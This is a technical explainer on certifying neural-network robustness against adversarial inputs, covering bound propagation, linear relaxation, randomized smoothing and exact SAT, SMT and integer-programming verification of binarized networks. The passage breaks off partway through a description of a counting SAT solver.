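# Robustness certification of binarized neural networks, transformers and video classifiers

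## What does a robustness certificate prove, and how is one computed?

Robustness certification means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Most of the networks studied are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, compute a score for every label in a fixed list, and return the label with the highest score. The network computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each of its units (neurons), and applies an activation function to the results. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

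A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs very close to them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier give the wrong label. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have since defeated most of the heuristic ones (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). Certification is meant to end this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks.

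### What the proof covers

A certificate's perturbation set is the set of altered inputs it covers. The usual choice for images is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every image whose colour values each differ from the original by at most ε. If colour values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows every value to change at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Neither ball closely matches how photographs vary in the world, so a certificate for an ℓ∞ ball gives no guarantee against rain, rotation or a sticker on a road sign.

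A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer on every input in the perturbation set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, expresses this as a minimisation problem. For each incorrect label, let M be the lowest value, over the perturbation set, of the correct label's score minus that label's score. If M is above zero for every incorrect label, the classifier is robust on that set. A verifier (a program that produces certificates) rarely needs the exact value of M, because a proven lower bound above zero is enough. Most of the methods below compute such a bound with little computation.

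An attack searches for an input that makes the same gap negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts at a point in the perturbation set and repeatedly steps in the direction that shrinks the gap. If it reaches an input where the gap is negative, the network is not robust. If it never does, the network may or may not be robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same perturbation set that the network classified as a 2.

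A verifier is sound if every input it certifies as robust is in fact robust. Soundness is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete, or exact, if it always determines whether an input is robust, given enough time. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, either the network is not robust there or the verifier's bounds were too loose, and the output does not show which.

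Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true robust radius.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate. It therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on that share.

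### Carrying bounds through the layers

A very small network shows how the methods differ in proving robustness. It has one input x and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is the difference y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The original input is 0 and the perturbation set is every x in [−1, 1], so the true output is always 0. A classifier that returns "A" when y is below a threshold and "B" otherwise is therefore robust on this set for any threshold above zero.

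Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues describe each incoming interval by its midpoint μ and half-width r. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Since ReLU never decreases, the verifier can apply it directly to the interval's two endpoints. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

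In the example, each hidden neuron gets the interval [0, 1]. The lowest difference these intervals allow is 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0, so IBP returns [−1, 1] for y. Both extremes require one neuron to be at 1 and the other at 0, which no x can produce. IBP includes them because intervals don't record that the two neurons depend on the same input. In a deep network this error compounds at every layer, and on normally trained networks the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

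Interval bound propagation does much better on networks trained for it. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bounds into the training loss, so that the network learned weights for which the bounds were tight. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they cut the share of test images without a certificate at ε = 0.3 from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%, using an exact solver for the final check. How loose the bounds are therefore depends partly on the network, and certified accuracies from differently trained networks are weak evidence of which verifier is better.

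Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence that interval bounds lose. If a ReLU's input lies in [l, u] and the interval does not cross zero, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If the interval does cross zero, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. Choosing a slope of 0.5 for the lower line gives 0.5x. The highest possible y is then (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = 0.5, because the x terms cancel. By symmetry the lowest is −0.5, so y lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This is tight enough to certify the classifier at a threshold of 0.75, which the interval bounds could not do.

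CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), does this for whole networks by working backwards from an output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, then multiplies through by the weights. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a single linear function of the input, whose maximum over a ball has a closed form. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the maximum is the function's value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

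The slope of the lower line, α, can be chosen freely. In the example, the upper bound on y is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|, so slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1, which is no better than the interval bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the two lines the same slope. That works best in the example because the example is symmetric, but most networks are not symmetric in this way. Zhang and colleagues let the slopes differ from neuron to neuron and certified radii up to 26% larger. Later versions of CROWN tune the slopes by gradient ascent.

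Zonotopes give a similar result using a different representation. A zonotope writes every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. With x as the symbol e₁, the first ReLU becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where the new symbol e₂ represents the approximation error, and the second becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃. Subtracting cancels e₁ and leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which again ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. The two errors are actually identical, but they don't cancel because the zonotope represents them with separate symbols.

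A star set of images, as defined in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020), contains every image that can be written as an anchor image plus a weighted sum of generator images, where the weights satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A convolution or any other linear layer maps a star set exactly onto another star set. The layer is applied to the anchor and, without its constant terms, to the generators, while the inequalities stay the same. Star sets are also easier to compute with than general polyhedra, according to *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on them. Finding a neuron's exact range is slow, however, because it requires linear programming. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at a hundredth of a second per program, finding the exact ranges of all values in a single 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about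 ten hours, so they compute rough ranges first and solve linear programs only for the cases that those ranges don't settle.

When a ReLU's input range crosses zero, a star-set verifier either splits the star in two, which is exact, or keeps one star and confines the neuron to the triangle between max(x, 0) and the upper line. The triangle is the tightest convex shape for one neuron, but it does not help here, because the largest difference it allows is 0.5x + 0.5 − max(x, 0), which peaks at 0.5 when x = 0. This is a small instance of the convex barrier, the result that no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can beat linear programming over these triangles. Li and colleagues report that linear programming can take hours or days for one image on a typical mid-sized network, and that the radius it certifies is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one. Tighter bounds require treating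 several neurons jointly or splitting into cases.

### Exact encodings and case splitting

A ReLU is one of two linear functions, depending on the sign of its input, so a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic can represent it exactly. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept the definition directly: either x < 0 and z = 0, or x ≥ 0 and z = x. Mixed-integer solvers use a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For the range [−1, 1], the constraints on a neuron z are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ δ and z ≤ x + 1 − δ. Setting δ = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces it to equal x. The verifier then uses the solver to search for a counterexample, such as an x in [−1, 1] with y ≥ 0.25. The example's two neurons have four combinations of δ values, and all four force y = 0. The solver therefore reports that no counterexample exists, which is the certificate. A SAT solver, which decides whether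 a Boolean formula can be made true, cannot do arithmetic on real numbers, so it is poorly suited to ReLU networks.

The number of settings doubles with every neuron whose sign is uncertain, so practical solvers delay splitting neurons into two cases. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, allows its candidate solution to violate some ReLU constraints, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron only after repeated repairs have failed.

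Branch and bound combines splitting with the quickly computed bounds of the previous methods. The verifier first bounds M. If the lower bound is above zero, it has a certificate, and if the upper bound is zero or less, it reports that the input is not robust. Otherwise it picks a neuron of uncertain sign, makes one subproblem where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is not, and bounds each again. In the example, one split is enough with linear bounds, because both neurons are 0 for x < 0 and their difference is x − x = 0 for x ≥ 0. The same split is not enough with interval bounds, because for x ≥ 0 both neurons still range over [0, 1], so the interval bound on their difference is [−1, 1].

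The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on the same benchmarks with fixed time limits. The 2026 benchmarks included binarized traffic-sign networks and small image transformers. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound verifier that runs linear relaxation on graphics processors.

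Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on realistic problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on two networks trained for certifiability, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At ε = 2/255, the narrower network classified 83.54% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided at the cutoff. The wider network classified 85.37% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so it is not yet known which is more robust.

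Soundness is also easier to prove than to implement. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Li and colleagues cite two groups who exploited rounding errors to fool verifiers that were complete in theory. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had none.

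### Lipschitz margins and random noise

Two other families of methods do not track individual neurons. One uses a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If the correct label leads by a gap g at the original input, and L is a Lipschitz constant for that gap, no perturbation shorter than g/L can close it. The simplest way to get L is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices (the most each matrix can stretch a vector). In the example, both matrices have norm √2, so L = 2 and the bound on y is [−2, 2]. This is looser than the interval bound, even though y is constant. The approach is useful when designers build a limit on L into the network, for instance with layers that cannot stretch distances.

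Randomized smoothing gives up on the original network and certifies a different classifier made from it. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 ball of radius

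R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure. Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, so for a short δ the old and new distributions largely overlap. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability pA at the original input, the one whose top-label probability falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. In the two-label case, that probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since this worst-case classifier is possible, pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger ball.

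pA can't be computed exactly, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on pA, set pB = 1 − pA, and abstained if the bound on pA was not above one half. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. A classifier that always outputs y is robust at every distance, but even when all 100,000 noisy copies are labeled y, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

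In return, smoothing works on networks of any size and design. In 2019 it was the only method to have certified classifiers for full-resolution ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3, and certifying each image took 110 seconds. Smoothing gives weak guarantees for ℓ∞ balls, because an ℓ2 radius covers an ℓ∞ radius smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour image √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects against a uniform change of only a third of one colour step.

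### Three broken assumptions

Binarized networks replace ReLU with the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. It therefore has no useful slope for a linear relaxation, but two-valued neurons are well suited to SAT solvers.

Self-attention in transformers multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The lines above bound a function of one variable, so they can't be applied directly to this product, which is a function of two.

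A video classifier takes many more input values than an image classifier. Sixteen colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels hold about 2.4 million values. These values are also correlated, since neighbouring frames are nearly alike and a real disturbance, such as dirt on the lens, tends to affect many frames in the same way.

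## How does a network with binary weights become a problem of logic?

A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts most of its weights, and the outputs of its hidden neurons, to −1 and +1. Each binary weight takes one bit to store, compared with 32 in an ordinary network. According to *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020), such a network can also run up to 58 times faster than an ordinary one. The product of two binary values is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so a processor can replace multiplication with XNOR, an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bits match, and then count the ones. This makes BNNs attractive for phones and embedded devices with little memory and power. They usually lose some accuracy and are harder to train, because the sign function used to binarize values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere,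 which gradient descent cannot use to update the weights. This training problem does not affect a verifier, which works on the trained network with its weights fixed.

A BNN consists of blocks, and each block does three things. For one neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the steps are:

- linear map: y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ
- batch normalization: z = γ(y − μ)/σ + β
- sign: output +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

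Batch normalization keeps the sums in a convenient range during training. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y over the training data, and γ and β are learned along with the weights. All four are constant after training. The linear map can also be a convolution. The last layer has no sign function, because classification requires comparable scores.

### Folding four constants into one threshold

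Only the sign of z leaves the block, so a verifier can solve z ≥ 0 for y and forget about z. Let T = μ − σβ/γ. If γ is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when y ≥ T. If γ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron outputs +1 exactly when y ≤ T. Since y is a whole number, T can be rounded up in the first case and down in the second without changing any output. (If γ is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of β.)

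The sum can also be expressed as a count. Let k be the number of inputs that agree with their weights. Each agreement adds 1 to y and each disagreement subtracts 1, so y = 2k − n. The condition y ≥ T becomes k ≥ (n + T)/2, and y ≤ T becomes k ≤ (n + T)/2. If +1 means "true" and −1 means "false", an input x with weight +1 agrees when x is true, and one with weight −1 agrees when not-x is true. The neuron's condition is therefore a cardinality constraint, which requires at least, or at most, a certain number of these n statements to be true.

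Suppose a neuron has weights (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), γ = 2, μ = 1.6, σ = 4 and β = 0.3. Then T = 1.6 − 4 × 0.3/2 = 1, so the neuron outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at least 1. This requires k ≥ (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so at least three of x₁, x₂, not-x₃, x₄ and not-x₅ must be true. If γ is −2 instead, T = 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and k ≤ 3.6, so the neuron outputs +1 when at most three are true.

The reversal for negative γ is easy to get wrong. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into Boolean logic, but its text changes only the rounding when γ is negative and keeps the "at least". Taken literally, that would give y ≥ 2 in the second example instead of the correct y ≤ 2. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changes both the rounding and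 the direction of the inequality.

Another advantage of BNNs, according to Jia and Rinard, is that the verifier does no floating-point arithmetic, so it avoids the kind of rounding errors that have led verifiers of real-valued networks to wrong results. This holds if the deployed network also uses the folded threshold. In the example with γ = 2, an input with y = 1 gives exactly z = 0, so the output should be +1. A computer that evaluates the batch normalization formula in double precision, in the order written above, gets about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and outputs −1.

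### Writing a count as clauses

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses as input. Each clause joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and the solver looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. The condition "at least three of five literals are true" can be written directly as ten clauses, one for each choice of three literals, because at most two may be false. This method is impractical for larger neurons, since "at least 50 of 100" would need about 10²⁹ clauses.

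Narodytska and colleagues instead build a sequential counter, a standard construction that introduces extra variables for the running total. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. Each one follows from two others:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1))

The first i literals contain at least j true ones if the first i − 1 already do, or if the first i − 1 contain at least j − 1 and the next literal is true. Four short clauses express this rule. A final equivalence sets the neuron's output equal to the last entry of the counter, and this output becomes an input literal in the next layer.

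For the five-input neuron, the counter has 15 variables, and r(5, 3) is the output. Suppose the input is (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1). The five literals are then true, false, true, false, false, and the running total is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. It never reaches 3, so r(5, 3) is false and the neuron outputs −1. The original formula gives the same result, with y = −1 and z = −1.

A counter for n literals and a bound of b needs about n × b extra variables, so a neuron with 100 inputs and a bound of 50 needs about 5,000. Narodytska and colleagues encoded networks with four hidden blocks of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had 12 million clauses.

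Jia and Rinard point to cardinality networks as one way to cut this down. These are a different circuit, whose size grows with n(log b)². Their own solver and the one in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) handle the counts directly, without translating them into clauses.

Binary weights also let neurons share parts of the calculation. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, translate each neuron into a hardware circuit that performs XNOR, counts the ones and compares the count with a threshold. Because each weight has only two possible values, many neurons in a layer have identical weights on some group of inputs. The circuit can count that group once and pass the result to all of them. If three neurons have identical weights on the same 40 inputs, the circuit counts 40 terms instead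 of 120. Finding the best groups is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues use a greedy search to find good ones. Real-valued weights almost never coincide in this way, so ordinary networks can't use this method.

### Adding the question to the formula

To check robustness, the verifier adds two conditions to the clauses that describe the network: the input lies in the perturbation set, and the network labels it incorrectly. A satisfying assignment is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a robustness certificate. The encoding is exact and SAT solvers are complete, so the method is sound and complete.

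For an ℓ∞ ball, the first condition requires each pixel to change by a whole number between −ε and ε and to stay within the valid range, such as 0 to 255. Standard translations turn these integer constraints into clauses. Narodytska and colleagues note that the same approach covers any norm that linear constraints can express, which includes ℓ1 (the total size of the changes) but not ℓ2.

The second condition requires comparing scores. Label i beats label j when the difference of their weighted sums is at least the difference of their biases. An input cancels out if both labels give it the same weight and counts double if the weights differ, so the comparison is again a cardinality constraint, over only the inputs whose weights differ. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, one label has weights (+1, −1) and bias −0.5, and the other has weights (−1, +1) and bias 0.2. The first label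 wins only if x₁ and not-x₂ are both true. For a robustness query, a verifier only has to encode that at least one wrong label beats the right one, not the full ranking of labels.

Ties between labels need some care, because scores built from whole numbers are equal more often than real-valued ones. Narodytska and colleagues assume that ties don't occur. Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one, which matches the deployed classifier only if that classifier resolves ties in favour of the right label.

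Jia and Rinard also keep batch normalization in the last layer, but force all labels to share one scale factor. With separate factors, the inputs would no longer cancel or double exactly when labels are compared. Sharing the scale did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a small convolutional network reached 55.22% with a shared scale, 54.74% with separate ones, and 52.04% with no batch normalization in the last layer.

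### Pixels are not bits

The first layer receives pixels, each with up to 256 values, so its sums are not counts of true statements. Encoding the integer arithmetic directly is possible but makes the formula much harder to solve.

Narodytska and colleagues put a batch normalization and a sign function in front of the network to turn each grey pixel into a single bit. This lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by less than one percentage point and made the problem much smaller. For example, if a pixel's bit flips at 127.5 and ε is 5, only pixels with values from 123 to 132 can flip, and every other bit is fixed before the solver starts. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so much of the robustness may come from thresholding the input rather than from anything the later layers have learned.

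Jia and Rinard keep more of the image by rounding each pixel to a multiple of a step size s and encoding the multiple as a count. If the perturbation allows every multiple from a to b, the count is a + t₁ + … + t_{b−a}, where each tᵢ is a Boolean variable that counts as 1 when true. Extra clauses force the true variables to come first, so that each value has only one encoding. Each pixel then enters a first-layer neuron as several literals with the same weight, and the neuron's condition is again a cardinality constraint. Batch normalization absorbs the factor s.

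For handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Jia and Rinard used s = 0.61, slightly more than twice their largest ε of 0.3. A perturbed pixel varies over a range at most 0.6 wide, so it can round to at most two neighbouring multiples of s and needs at most one Boolean variable. At ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can round to 0 or to 0.61, while a black pixel always rounds to 0. The certificate still covers every real-valued image in the ball because the rounding is part of the classifier, but the classifier can distinguish only three shades of grey.

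### Mixed-integer programming

The mixed-integer encoding of ReLU carries over to the sign function with small changes. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) give each sign neuron a binary variable δ and bounds l and u on its input z. The output is 1 − 2δ, and the constraints are lδ ≤ z ≤ u(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces z ≥ 0 and an output of +1, while δ = 1 forces z ≤ 0 and an output of −1. Similar constraints describe ReLU and max-pooling layers, so the method accepts real-valued inputs and partly binarized networks. The verifier adds linear constraints for the perturbation set and for a wrong label, and any feasible solution is a counterexample.

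At z = 0, these constraints allow either output, although the real neuron always outputs +1. That is harmless for certificates, since the solver considers more behaviour than the network has. It does mean that a reported counterexample may be false. Folding the threshold first avoids the problem. The five-input neuron's sum can only be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, so with an output variable v of 0 or 1 the constraints are

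−5 + 6v ≤ y ≤ −1 + 6v.

If v = 1, y lies between 1 and 5, and if v = 0, it lies between −5 and −1, so no value of y allows both values of v. Kim and Luedtke (2025) use constraints of this type in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. They also show how to search over all wrong labels in one problem instead of solving a separate problem for each. The problem stays linear with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbation sets, while ℓ2 adds a quadratic constraint that the same solvers can handle.

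This encoding is weak because solvers first drop the requirement that v be a whole number, solve the easier problem, and branch only where they must. When y = 1, the neuron is certainly on, but the constraints above allow any fractional v from 1/3 to 1. With 101 inputs, they would allow any v from about 0.02 to 1, which barely restricts it. Constraints that a large constant can switch off (big-M constraints) are often this loose, and Kim and Luedtke name them as the reason the natural formulation is hard to solve.

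One neuron can be described exactly without fractions, but the number of inequalities required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kim and Luedtke therefore look for a few useful inequalities. Working forward one layer at a time, they check whether anything in the perturbation set can change each neuron's output. If not, they fix its value. They then look for pairs of neurons that can never take a particular combination of values. These checks are small problems without big-M constraints, and every answer tightens the large problem.

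### An SMT solver with rules for sign

Amir and colleagues extend Reluplex, the SMT-based verifier that repairs violated ReLU constraints one by one. They represent a sign neuron as a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output, and add three rules. The first two repair a violated sign constraint by setting f to −1 if b is negative and to 1 if b is zero or positive. If repairs don't resolve the violation, the third rule splits the problem into two cases, one with b ≥ 0 and f = 1, and the other with b < 0 and f = −1. The linear solver cannot express strict inequalities, so the second case uses b ≤ −ε′ for a very small ε′. The method is sound and complete provided that ε′ is small enough.

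In one of their examples of this loop, a network has two inputs, the first between 1 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. It computes b = 0.5 × (first − second + 1), then f = sign(b), then the output 2f. The query is for an input whose output is at most 5. The linear solver proposes inputs 1 and 0, which give b = 1, but it also proposes f = −1 and an output of −2. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but f has the wrong sign. The second rule sets f to 1, which breaks the equation for the output, so the linear solver changes the output to 2. All the constraints now hold, and the solver returns the input without splitting the problem into cases.

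Most of the engineering is meant to avoid splits. If b cannot cross zero within its bounds, the sign neuron becomes a constant. When a split is unavoidable, the solver checks the first few undecided neurons and gives priority to one whose input range [l, u] is balanced around zero, so that neither half is much harder to solve than the other.

Amir and colleagues' method has rules for sign, ReLU and max-pooling, so one query can mix all three, which a SAT encoding cannot readily do. They used it to verify an XNOR-Net, which combines binarized and real-valued layers, and they believe they were the first to do so.

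### Why straight lines fit a jump badly

Both of these alternatives use linear relaxation to decide which cases need splitting, and linear relaxation suits the sign function poorly. For a neuron whose input lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, Amir and colleagues give the tightest convex region around the sign function. The region lies between −1 and 1 and has two sloping sides, one from (l, −1) to (0, 1) and the other from (0, −1) to (u, 1). At an input of 0 it extends from −1 to 1, a gap of 2 regardless of the values of l and u.

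The gap can't be smaller because the sign function jumps at 0. Its value there is +1, but just to the left it is −1, and a region with straight sides that contains all of those points must contain both ends of the jump. ReLU's gap at 0 is −lu/(u − l), which shrinks with the interval. It is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 0.005 on [−0.01, 0.01], while the sign function's gap is 2 on both. A smaller ε or a finer division of the input region therefore steadily improves a ReLU relaxation, but it doesn't improve a sign relaxation at 0 until the interval no longer contains 0.

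Methods that bound each neuron with only one line above and one below do even worse. Amir and colleagues use the sloping sides as those lines. On an interval symmetric around zero, the upper line reaches 3 at the right-hand end, although the sign function never exceeds 1. The line's slope is 2/|l|, so on a narrow interval it is very steep and multiplies any looseness in the bounds from earlier layers.

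Linear relaxation still helps a little. In another example from Amir and colleagues, the input x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). Interval bounds give a lower bound of −2. The linear program raises this to −8/9 because its constraints tie both neurons to the same x. The true minimum is 0, since no x makes both terms negative.

*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lines with polynomials. If a = sign(b), then a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0, and these two conditions determine a except when b = 0. The paper relaxes the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, which optimises over a matrix whose entries stand for products of pairs of variables. The matrix keeps information about how neurons vary together, which is lost with separate lines. The bounds were up to 55% more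 accurate than linear ones, and they also work for ℓ2 balls and real-valued inputs. Like any relaxation, the method is incomplete.

### The worst case

Binarization does not make exact verification easier in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a BNN behave in a specified bad way is NP-complete, the same class as for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

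The hardness proof works in the opposite direction, building a network from a formula. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) gives a particularly simple version. The neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2) outputs −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it computes "or". The neuron that adds m inputs and subtracts m − 1 outputs +1 only if all of them are +1, so it computes "and". One "or" neuron per clause and a single "and" neuron on top can reproduce any SAT problem, so a fast verifier for BNNs could also solve any SAT problem quickly.

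The difficulty depends on the perturbation set as well as the network. Goyal and Dutta study occlusion, in which an attacker covers a rectangle of the image. Finding a successful attack is NP-complete if the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately, but takes polynomial time if the whole rectangle must have one colour c. For a fixed position of the rectangle, the input to each first-layer neuron is a linear function of c, so the neuron changes its output at most once as c increases. Later layers depend on c only through those outputs. With N neurons in the first layer, there are therefore at most N colours at which anything changes, and running the network on each of these and on one colour from each interval between, below and above them covers every case.

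## How large a binarized network can be verified exactly, and how robust is it?

NP-completeness rules out a fast method that works on every binarized network (unless P = NP), but the networks people train may be easier to verify than the worst case. In 2018, exact solvers could verify networks with a few hundred binary neurons and often needed more than a minute per image. By 2020, Jia and Rinard could verify networks with about 60,000 in under a fifth of a second. Most of that improvement came from training networks to be easy to verify, which made them less accurate.

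### The first few hundred neurons

Narodytska and colleagues tested their 500-neuron networks on MNIST and on two harder variants, one with randomly rotated digits and one with patches of photographs behind the digits. The networks' accuracy was 95.7%, 71% and 70% respectively. They took 200 correctly classified images from each set and allowed 300 seconds per image. At ε = 1 colour step out of 255, a SAT solver decided robustness for 180 of the 200 MNIST images, in 77 seconds on average, and an integer programming solver did so for 130.

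They also tried splitting the formula in two after the network's first block. One solver call finds a perturbation and the first-block outputs it produces. A second call checks whether those outputs can lead to a wrong label. If they can't, the second call reports which of the outputs were enough to rule out a wrong label, and the search skips every perturbation that produces them. This halved the average time on MNIST but settled nine fewer images. On rotated digits it settled 197 images, up from 179.

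The settled images include those for which the solver found an adversarial example. On digits with photographic backgrounds, the divided search proved 138 of the 200 images robust at ε = 1, 21 at ε = 3 and 4 at ε = 5. It left 84 undecided at ε = 5, so at most 88 could be robust to a change of five colour steps.

Amir and colleagues ran their SMT method on a smaller MNIST network, with 220 hidden neurons and 90% accuracy. With eight processor cores and 5,000 seconds per query, it settled 458 of 500 queries. The rule for choosing which neuron to split mattered most. When they replaced it with their tool's default, which halves the input region instead, the count fell to 218. Switching off the linear programming step slightly raised the count, which fits the poor match between straight lines and a jump. (The paper describes pixel values from 0 to 1 but tests perturbations as large as 15, so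 it is hard to say how robust the network was.)

The XNOR-Net tested was partly binarized and had two convolutional blocks, with three and two filters. It correctly classified 70.97% of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Out of 300 queries, each with a two-hour limit, the solver proved robustness in 138, taking 9 seconds on average, and found counterexamples in 65, taking 22 minutes on average. The other 97 timed out.

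### A SAT solver that counts

Jia and Rinard's system, EEV (efficient and exact verification), consists of a new solver and a new way of training. The solver, MiniSatCS, is a modified version of MiniSat, a small and fast SAT solver.

SAT solvers of this kind choose a value for one variable and derive everything that follows from it. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination. Most of the computation is spent on derivation. An ordinary clause allows a derivation only when all its literals but one are false, because the last one must then be true.

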